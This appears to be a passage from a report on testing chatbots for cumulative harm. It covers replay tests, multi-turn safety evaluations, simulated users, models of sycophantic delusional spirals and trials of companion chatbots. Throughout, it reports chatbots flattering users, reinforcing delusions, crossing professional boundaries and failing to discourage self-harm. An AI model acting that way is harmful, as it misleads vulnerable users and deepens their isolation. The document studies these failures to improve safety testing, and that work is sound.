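A replay can estimate how much the history changed the chance of a harmful final reply. The earlier mediation example used hypothetical rates, with 5% of final replies harmful after a safe history and 40% after a harmful one. With the right model and records, an expert could measure both rates for a real conversation.

Replaying a conversation can also show whether another model or safeguard would have answered differently. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of tests, compared with 28.0% in the original transcripts. But a plaintiff who argues that the company should have used a safer design must point to one that was available at the time. GPT-4 Turbo came out before GPT-4o and showed less delusional behaviour, but it discouraged self-harm less often, so it wasn't safer in every respect.

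Having a safer model write the final reply to a harmful history tests only the effect of switching models at the end. If the user had talked to the safer model from the first day, its earlier replies might have been different, and the user might never have sent the last message.

No replay can show how the person would have reacted to a different reply. Even if a replay shows that a safeguard would have produced an excellent reply 99% of the time, the company could argue that the user had already decided what to do and would have ignored that reply.

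### Simulated users as a partial substitute

An expert can study a different final reply by replacing the original in the log with a safe one and continuing the conversation with a second language model playing the user. This can show whether the chatbot would have stayed safe if the user had pushed back, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the real user would have done so.

Models playing a role tend to stray from it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and suggests that sycophancy may worsen this. A simulated user may accept help because the model playing them is agreeable, which would make almost any safe reply look effective. Simulated users can also do things that no real person would. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and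 arrived at hospital, apparently without pausing the chat.

Conversations with simulated users also diverge. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes two conversations with the same simulated former teacher, one with a chatbot that first assessed the user's beliefs and one without that step. By turn 13 they had diverged, although in both the teacher planned to take her mother out of a medical facility against medical advice. Such a comparison is useful for studying how a safeguard affects a whole conversation, but after a few turns it no longer isolates the effect of a single reply.

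An expert who uses a simulated user should first check it against the real one. For example, the log may contain 20 earlier occasions when the chatbot urged the user to talk to someone. If the real user brushed off the advice 18 times and the simulated user accepts it 10 times, the simulation is too optimistic. The real user's responses are probably better evidence than the simulation. But a user who brushed off advice in March might have accepted it on the last night, or the other way round.

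### A design for one disputed final reply

Four versions of the history are enough to separate most of the possibilities. Each version ends with the user's real last message, and every replay uses the original model version, instructions and settings. The results here are invented and assume 200 replies per version of the history.

| Version | What comes before the last message | Harmful replies |
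|---|---|---|
| Full history | All the turns, memories and summaries the original chatbot had | 80 (40%) |
| Last session only | The last conversation, with no memories | 44 (22%) |
| No history | Nothing but the company's instructions | 10 (5%) |
| Neutral history | Harmless conversation and memories of the same length as the full history | 14 (7%) |

The "full history" is only what the original software put in the context window that night. If the model received 300 messages and a page of notes, replaying the conversation with all 20,000 messages would test a different chatbot from the one the user talked to.

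The neutral history should match the real one in the number and length of its turns. Harmless conversations from the same user are the best source, because they keep the user's writing style. The expert should use several neutral histories, in case one happens to contain something that affects the reply.

In this example, a neutral history and no history differ by only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5 either way, so length alone probably didn't matter much. The content of the full history adds 33 points. The earlier sessions and memories appear to account for 18 of them, give or take 9, but part of that could be due to length, since the full history is longer than the last session alone. A fifth version, with neutral material followed by the real last session, would show whether the extra length matters.

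If the real history never prevented a harmful reply that the neutral history would have produced, the chance that this reply depended on the real history is 33 ÷ 40, or about 83%. This but-for estimate applies only to the reply. The chance that the harm depended on the history could be higher or lower, since the history may also have affected the user directly.

If all four versions produced harmful replies about 40% of the time, the model was prone to this reply whatever came before it, and the history would matter mainly for its effect on the user. If the rate were 40% with no history and 5% with the full history, the history had made the chatbot safer, and the original reply was an unlucky exception. If no version produced a harmful reply in 200 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the expert should check for missing records before calling the original reply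 a fluke.

Scorers shouldn't know which version produced each reply, but they need to know the user's real situation. A reply that looks harmless on its own can look dangerous to someone who knows the history, as with the last reply to Sewell Setzer. Scorers can therefore record two judgments, one for whether the reply was reasonable given the model's input and one for what it would have meant to this user.

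As with the codebook, both sides should agree in advance on the histories and the number of replies. Otherwise, each side could keep trying neutral histories until it got the result it wanted. If the original model is no longer available, testing its successor can't replace testing the original, since the same conversation made GPT-4o more dangerous and GPT-5.2 Instant safer.

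## Testing a chatbot over many turns before release

A replay test starts from a real, disputed conversation. No such conversation exists before a release, so developers have to invent users and guess what they will write. A court may later consider their choice of tests when deciding what the company could have foreseen and whether it was careless.

A single-turn evaluation scores one reply to one isolated message, while a multi-turn evaluation scores a chatbot's behaviour across a conversation. Most published tests of how chatbots respond to distress still put all the distress in one message.

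### What a single message leaves out

A single-turn evaluation leaves out the conversation history, which can change the chatbot's reply. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses a scripted everyday conversation of 21 exchanges. The user asks for help with tasks such as cooking pasta and answering a friend, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. One version puts all five signs in the user's last message, and the other puts one in every fifth message. Two community mental health support workers set the weakest acceptable response for each scenario.

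| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

When the signs were spread out, the support workers hardly changed what they expected, but four of the models responded far more weakly. Both versions of the conversation were the same length, so this difference comes from spreading out the signs, not from the number of messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

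GPT-5.5's 3% score makes it look worse than it was, because the standard was demanding. It still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The scores also cover only the last reply, so a chatbot got no credit for recommending a doctor ten messages earlier.

Some replies are dangerous only because of what came before them. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 scenarios in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to treat themselves, asks for medication, and then asks two follow-up questions, such as what dose doctors normally use. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This doesn't show that longer conversations made the models less safe, since the later questions were different from the first. But a single-turn evaluation could easily pass the same answer about doses, because it would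 leave out the user's plan.

Scoring replies separately also misses harm that comes from repetition. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, point out that a reply that is safe on its own can make a conversation harmful if the chatbot keeps giving it. Suppose a chatbot writes "I'm always here for you" at two in the morning. The message is kind once, and a rater who saw any single instance would pass it, but it may be part of the problem if the chatbot sends it on two hundred nights to someone who has stopped calling their friends.

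### How a small failure rate adds up

Single-turn evaluations also ignore how many replies a heavy user receives. If each reply has the same chance of failing a safety standard, and failures are independent of one another, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of replies)

At a failure rate of 0.01%, a user who receives 5,000 replies has about a 39% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^5000). At 0.1%, the chance is about 99%. The most active user in the *RealCompanion* logs would receive 5,000 replies in about three months if half of the messages were the chatbot's. A chatbot whose replies are 99.9% safe in testing can therefore fail nearly every heavy user at least once.

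Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, measured a similar effect with medical questions. They gave 17 models the possible answers either all at once or one at a time, with each new suggestion another chance to make a mistake. When every suggestion was wrong, GPT-5.2 rejected them all 21 to 35 percentage points less often if they came one at a time than if they came together.

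#### Why failures cluster

Failures aren't really independent. A model tends to continue the pattern in its context window, so one bad reply makes another more likely. Some users raise dangerous subjects every night, and most never do. A faulty update can affect everyone's replies on the same day.

Suppose the average failure rate is still 0.01%, but all the failures happen to one user in a hundred, whose replies fail 1% of the time:

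| After 5,000 replies each | Independent failures | Failures clustered in 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one failure | 39% | 1% |
| Average failures per affected user | 1.3 | 50 |

The total number of failures is the same in both columns. When failures cluster, most users see none and a few see many. That pattern is more worrying for cumulative influence, because fifty replies that endorse a delusion could change someone's beliefs in a way that one probably wouldn't. A company that knows only its average failure rate can't tell which pattern it has.

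Failures can also cluster where they do the most harm. If one in every thousand replies is to a suicidal message, and all the failures are among those replies, an overall failure rate of 0.01% means that the chatbot fails in one of every ten replies to suicidal messages.

Clustering makes a test less informative than its size suggests, too. Even if replies were independent, a tester would need about 30,000 of them without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. When replies in the same conversation resemble each other, a standard correction gives the number of independent replies that would carry as much information:

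effective number = total replies ÷ (1 + (replies per conversation − 1) × correlation)

If replies within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, then 4,000 replies from 200 conversations of 20 replies each provide only as much information as about 600 independent replies (4,000 ÷ 6.7). *Lost in Delusion* accounts for this with a statistical model that groups replies by conversation and conversations by simulated user. The spread between conversations can be large. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website, its average score for escalating the drama of a conversation was only 0.28 per reply, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44, and a few conversations were much worse than the average.

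### When chatbots first cross a line

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded when a chatbot first crossed a boundary with each of 50 simulated patients. A chatbot crossed a boundary if, for example, it promised that everything would certainly be fine, took on the role of a therapist, or presented itself as the patient's main support. They tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, all of which have newer successors, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges. The simulated patients applied static pressure by following a planned escalation whatever the chatbot wrote, and adaptive pressure by looking for weak points in each reply and pushing on them.

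The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations under static pressure and 88% under adaptive pressure. In those conversations, the first crossing came on average at exchange 9.21 under static pressure and exchange 4.64 under adaptive pressure. A test that stopped after five exchanges would therefore have missed many of the failures under static pressure.

These averages are also evidence against a constant risk per reply. A constant risk that totalled about 87% over 20 exchanges would be roughly 10% per exchange, and the average first crossing would have come at about exchange 7.3. It came later under static pressure, so the risk must have risen as the conversation went on. It came earlier under adaptive pressure, so the chatbots that held out at first were less likely to cross afterwards.

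The rising risk under static pressure doesn't prove that long conversations weaken safeguards, because the patients' messages also became more extreme. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the later messages alone for comparison. They also defined a crossing broadly. About half of the crossings were promises of certainty, which are bad practice with an anxious patient but much less serious than encouraging self-harm.

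#### Whether single-turn rankings hold up

Someone choosing between models may care more about which is safest than about exact failure rates. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 downloadable models on 715 single messages and 100 scripts with four user messages each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The best model on single messages, InternLM2.5-20B, came third on the scripts. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

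Some of this reshuffling may be due to the different scenarios in the two parts of the test rather than the number of turns. On the scripts, the models did worst when the user built up a relationship over several messages and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy, a weakness that matters for companion chatbots. Their replies contributed to the risk in 70% of those conversations. Even GLM-4-32B, which did best on the scripts overall, failed six out of ten of those conversations.

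### Scripted users, simulated users and real transcripts

A scripted user sends the same messages to every model, regardless of the replies. Peart and colleagues chose this method so that differences between models couldn't come from differences in what the user wrote. But if the chatbot asks how the user is sleeping, the user still sends the next scripted question, which is about dinner. A script also can't show how a chatbot's warmth leads a user to disclose more, so it leaves out the feedback loop behind a delusional spiral.

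A simulated user can respond to what the chatbot writes. Designers usually invent a biography for this user, but *AI Psychosis* (2026) used real people's Reddit posts to imitate their style and concerns. The conversations are more natural than scripted ones, but they soon diverge, as they do in a replay test.

Simulated users also tend to be easier to talk to than real people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of simulated user with people in 1,000 real conversations about practical tasks. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. If this carries over to companionship, a chatbot may pass a test because the simulated user explains their despair in full paragraphs,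 but miss the despair of a real person who types "cant sleep again".

A simulated conversation that looks realistic may still be a poor test. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found that existing simulators copied people's style but didn't reproduce how often, or in what way, AI agents failed with real users. Basing simulated users on records of real sessions brought the results closer. A developer with millions of real conversations is well placed to check whether its chatbot fails in the same ways, and as often, with simulated users as with real ones.

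Testing with real transcripts avoids the need to invent users. Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from real chat logs because earlier tests of delusions had relied on simulated conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 2,437 Reddit threads in which patients asked doctors questions. By the third question, GPT-5 had lost 11% of its initial score and Claude Haiku 27.5%, although they had started with the highest scores. But a real user's later messages respond to the original answers, so the conversation may stop making sense when a new model answers differently.

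Some tests combine these methods. Peart and colleagues describe one in which Kalinich and colleagues took real therapy transcripts and inserted statements that did or did not express suicidal thoughts at different points, up to 200 turns in. Models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared.

### Four tests and the limits of their memory

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench uses 30 opening prompts to start conversations about subjects such as conspiracies, mania and conscious AI. A language model plays the user, and an LLM judge scores each reply on nine behaviours, including pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the prompts both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, and had people score the replies alongside the judge.

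VERA-MH, developed mainly by researchers at the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. It uses 100 simulated users with different levels of risk and openness. An LLM judge rates each conversation on whether the chatbot detected possible danger, asked about it, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and kept to the limits of its role.

*Lost in Delusion* uses 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases. Each has two matched versions, one distressed and delusional and the other only distressed. With the delusional users, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported a delusion, compared with 41% from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% from three smaller open models. During the most dangerous phase, the small model OLMo 3 7B directed users to help in 37.2% of its replies to those who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of its replies to those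 who were also delusional. How quickly the user's distress escalated made no detectable difference.

| Test | Longest conversation | Memory of earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | 20 exchanges | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues' audit | 20 exchanges | Switched off by using temporary chats |
| VERA-MH | 30 turns | Excluded by design |
| *Lost in Delusion* | 16 exchanges | None |

In all four tests, every conversation is the chatbot's first with that user, and no time passes between sessions. Kirgis and colleagues had good reason to use temporary chats, which kept one test conversation from affecting the next. But as a result, none of these tests can detect chatbot drift over weeks or the effect of an incorrect stored note.

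One result suggests that leaving memory out of a test could change its outcome. *Lost in Delusion* also had the four open models summarize the conversation before each reply, which lowered by about 39% the odds that they would direct the user to help. The researchers suggest that summarizing may make the model rehearse the delusion. Companion chatbots use summaries to carry old conversations forward, so a similar effect could occur over months, though nobody has shown that it does.

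#### Testing the product people use

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on the API. GPT-4o scored worse through the API in Kirgis and colleagues' audit, which might suggest that API tests are more likely to overstate a chatbot's problems than to understate them.

Klem and Peters found mostly the opposite with newer models. They sent the same accounts of personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through the APIs and the consumer websites, with a fresh chat each time, and the websites were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, taking the user's side in both versions of the same conflict 82.3% of the time through the API but 43% of the time on its website.

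VERA-MH has a different limitation because it evaluates only the chatbot's text. A company may also have pop-up warnings, break reminders or staff who review dangerous conversations, so the score could understate the safety of a product with good safeguards.

### What developers report

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a court can conclude that the company knew of this kind of risk by then. The admission doesn't establish how much the safeguards weakened, or after how many messages.

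Developers have since reported large improvements. Peart and colleagues cite internal OpenAI tests in which GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Newer models have replaced all of these models.

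Peart and colleagues object that OpenAI's figure comes from conversations in which users state their distress clearly. In their own test, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations when the signs of distress were spread out, even though that model came after the improvement OpenAI reported. Both results can be true, because the tests and standards differ and a company can get better at handling explicit crises while still missing a gradual decline.

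A company's guidelines for its models may also affect the result. OpenAI tells its models not to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want. Peart and colleagues suggest this difference could help explain why the Claude models did better, but they didn't test it. Running one model under both sets of guidelines would be a simple test.

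Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The term "multi-turn" in a system card is vague because it covers anything from two exchanges to hundreds. To assess cumulative influence, a reader needs to know how long the conversations were, whether memory was on, whether the test used the consumer product, and whether the company scored whole conversations or only the last reply.

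### Designing a test that could detect drift

A test for drift must include a history of earlier conversations with the chatbot. One workable design is to run 40 sessions with each simulated user, dated across six months, and insert the same test messages in sessions 1, 10, 20 and 40. These could include a delusional claim, a hint of suicidal thoughts and a plan to cut off a friend. If the chatbot challenges the delusional claim in session 1 but endorses it in session 40, its behaviour has changed.

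Some of the simulated users should have six months of ordinary, cheerful conversations of the same length. As in a replay test, this separates the effect of a troubled history from the effect of any long history. The developer should also repeat the test messages with memory switched off. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) uses a similar comparison for factual questions, each asked with no history, after a conversation, and with stored memories.

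The test should run on the finished product, with its usual instructions, memory software and filters. Outside researchers would have to keep accounts open for months to do this properly, but a company could simulate those months by changing the dates in its own test system. It could also save accounts after a week, a month and six months of simulated use, then try each new model on copies of them. The saved conversations would contain an older model's replies, so some simulated users should still start from the beginning with the new model.

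To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest rise in harmful replies, from 5% to 10%, a developer needs about 430 independent conversations at each of the two points it compares. Kirgis and colleagues had 14 for each combination of model and interface, which is enough to detect only large differences.

#### Scoring the whole course of a conversation

An average over the whole conversation can hide the order of events. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user whose condition is getting worse.

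A developer should therefore report the rate of each behaviour by session, the time to the first failure, and the longest run of failures for any one user. It should also let some conversations continue after a bad reply to see whether the chatbot recovers. Cheng and colleagues stopped each conversation the first time the chatbot crossed a line, so they couldn't tell a single lapse from the start of a long decline.

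#### When clinicians disagree

Testing requires someone to decide what a good response is, and experts often disagree. In an early trial described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations, and their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question.

The developers then broke the rubric into narrower questions and trained the raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians rating 90 conversations agreed with each other at 0.77 on a measure similar to kappa, and that the LLM judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. These figures are good evidence that the trained raters and the judge applied the rubric consistently, but they don't show that the rubric is right. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and they gave mixed ratings for how realistic the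 simulated users were.

Peart and colleagues cite another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Training the raters more might hide such a disagreement without resolving it. If half of the clinicians think a chatbot should interrupt a cheerful conversation to ask about suicide, and the other half think that would drive the user away, the developer should publish that split alongside the average score. Publishing it would also help a court judge whether a company's choice was unreasonable or one that competent professionals might have made.

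### What single-turn tests still do well

Single-turn evaluations are cheap enough to run at scale. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 replies, which would have been impractical with six-month histories. A VERA-MH evaluation of one chatbot, with two conversations for each of 100 simulated users, costs about $220. At a similar price per message, simulating one user over 20,000 messages would cost several hundred dollars, and simulating 100 users would cost tens of thousands. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the model has to reread a longer history before each reply. A large developer can afford that before a major release, but probably not after every small update.

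They are also easy to repeat. A model can change while keeping its name, as GPT-5 did, so a safety result can go out of date within weeks. A developer can send the same thousand messages to every new version and find out the same day whether something has broken.

Single-turn tests can catch many failures, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm in reply to a first message, without raising disputes about drift or simulated users. Their results also predict longer ones to some extent. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical test, the ranking of models by their first replies had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by how often they later became unsafe, and only 4 of the 28 pairs of models changed places.

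A single-turn failure helps in attributing a particular harm because it shows how the model behaves without a long relationship with the user. If new users often got the same dangerous answer from the version involved, the months of conversation weren't needed to produce the final reply, and the company could have found the fault with a simple test. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it only shows how the chatbot treats someone on the first day.

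## What theory and long trials show about gradual influence on people

Tests before release measure what a chatbot writes, but not whether months of its replies change a person. Researchers have studied that question with mathematical models and experiments on volunteers.

### A spiral without a harmful reply

In theory, a chatbot can lead someone to a firm false belief without writing any reply that a reviewer would flag. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, demonstrate this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly from what the chatbot reports. The user wants to know whether some claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out at 50-50. Each round of conversation has four steps:

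1. The user states an opinion. The more they lean towards an answer, the more often they state it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. In a fixed share of its replies it is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
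4. The user revises their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. One misleading report raises the user's confidence in the falsehood from 50% to only 60%. But once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve, the user is more than 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of confidence within 100 rounds a catastrophic delusional spiral.

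In the model, this happens to about 0.8% of users with an impartial chatbot. The share rises to roughly 30% if half of the replies are sycophantic, meaning they are chosen only to agree with the user. If all of them are, half of the users end up certain of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to state first.

In this model, the last reply adds very little to the user's confidence. The report that takes a user past the 99% threshold raises their confidence only from 98.9% to 99.2%, while the first misleading report raises it by ten points. An investigator looking for the reply that changed the user's mind would find only small steps, with the largest ones early on.

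#### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from inventing evidence. Spirals became rarer but didn't stop, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to mention. When the user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a piece picked at random supports it 40% of the time.

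They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. Spirals again became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above about 60%, spirals became less common because the flattery was obvious. For these warned users, a chatbot that flattered them by selecting true facts was more dangerous than one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

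The effect on warned users is real but small. Someone who starts at 50-50, reasons perfectly and correctly understands how the chatbot might behave can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. The large effects occur in users who are "ideal" only in the sense that they reason correctly from a false assumption, that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a product has a billion users.

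The model can't be used to estimate how many real people spiral. Its numbers are arbitrary, though the researchers say the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other source of evidence besides the chatbot. It also starts at 50-50 on whether it lives in a false universe, which few people do. A user who began 99% sure of the truth would need a surplus of about 23 misleading reports instead of 12. The model leaves out loneliness, lost sleep and illness, and real users may respond to flattery differently from simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

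#### Adding the relationship

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a wider feedback loop that includes attachment. The user's beliefs enter the context window and shape the chatbot's replies. Those replies validate the beliefs and deepen the user's trust in the chatbot. The user then spends less time with people who might disagree. The researchers expect the loop to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in socially anxious people, because a chatbot won't reject them.

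As a first test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, play both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations of ten turns. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But they had instructed the model to play characters with set levels of paranoia, and no human took part, so the result mainly concerns how this model adapts to paranoid text.

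*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name because in a classic *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them, and a chatbot doesn't have psychosis. The paper also says that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from. This is a good reason not to treat the label as a diagnosis, but the feedback loop could exist whatever psychiatrists call it.

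### Trials that lasted weeks

To find out whether chatbots change real people over time, researchers have to assign the exposure at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with its user. In a joint MIT and OpenAI project, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) varied the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) varied how sycophantic the chatbot was. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) took AI assistants away from people who already used them.

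| Trial | People | Length and dose | Model | Randomly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Llama 3.1 70B | Five levels of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory on or off |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | GPT-4o | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; open, personal or non-personal topics |
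| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | GPT-4o | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Any AI assistant | 14 days or 1 day without AI |

Llama 3.1, like GPT-4o, has newer successors.

#### Attachment

Kirk and colleagues found clear effects on attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than people with a relationship-avoiding one. Their desire for future AI companionship was also about 6 points higher. A moderately relationship-seeking chatbot had the strongest effects, and the most intense version put people off. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

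Not all of these feelings grew with time. The relationship-seeking chatbot's lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, and people in every group came to feel less understood. Sadness at parting increased by about 2 points a week, slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. The researchers interpret this pattern as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That is worrying, but most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study.

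#### Mood and loneliness

After a month, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error of 0.05. An SD measures how much people typically differ from one another, and researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect. Kirk and colleagues also found no effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD.

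The differences between Fang and colleagues' groups were also small. After adjusting for time spent, users of either voice were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open conversations. Loneliness fell a little across the whole study, but there was no chatbot-free group, so the drop is only weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

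#### Relations with other people

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They used a second model to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Over three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot (0.19 SD). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one.

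Users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them, or become less willing to admit they might be wrong. They felt better straight after their conversations than users of the neutral version, but their general emotional well-being was no different. Social satisfaction was one of many outcomes, and the researchers had labelled it exploratory in advance, so the drop needs to be replicated. The comparison was with the neutral chatbot, so the drop also doesn't show that the sycophantic one left people worse off than having no chatbot.

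Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people less lonely than one day without it, by 0.10 SD. The difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the ban ended. The two-week group also reported meeting more people in person, but their emotional state and general well-being didn't change.

This is the best evidence so far that AI use can displace human contact, but it is weak evidence about companionship. Some 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished the study compared with 74% of the one-day group. Both factors could distort the comparison.

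#### Trials that found benefit or no effect

Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), some students at several universities received a wellness app called Flourish and others did not. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings. Negative feelings didn't change. Flourish was built to improve well-being, so the result may not carry over to an app built to keep people talking.

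*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games for the same amount of time. After 21 days, the researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Chatbot users did report a growing desire to connect with other people. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger influence on their social lives, but the researchers did not randomly assign that view.

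The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness for up to a week, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly first. The review also cites a survey in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent their suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to these users without the app, and claims that a chatbot caused a death have the same problem, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of claim on this evidence and dismiss the other.

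### Why heavier users may fare worse

In the most widely quoted result from Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Their average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. This result is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

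Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup or lose a job during the month. They start talking to the chatbot for twenty minutes a day instead of five, and their loneliness rises by 0.5 points. Without the chatbot it would have risen by 0.6. The heavier users then finish lonelier than everyone else, although the chatbot helped them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, doesn't correct for this, because the breakups and job losses came later. *Living with AI Companions* has the same limitation, since its participants also chose how much companionship to seek.

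Adjusting for time spent talking can also distort the randomised comparison. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. If those extra minutes make people lonelier, adjusting for them hides part of the engaging voice's harm, as adjusting for withdrawal did in the earlier flattery example.

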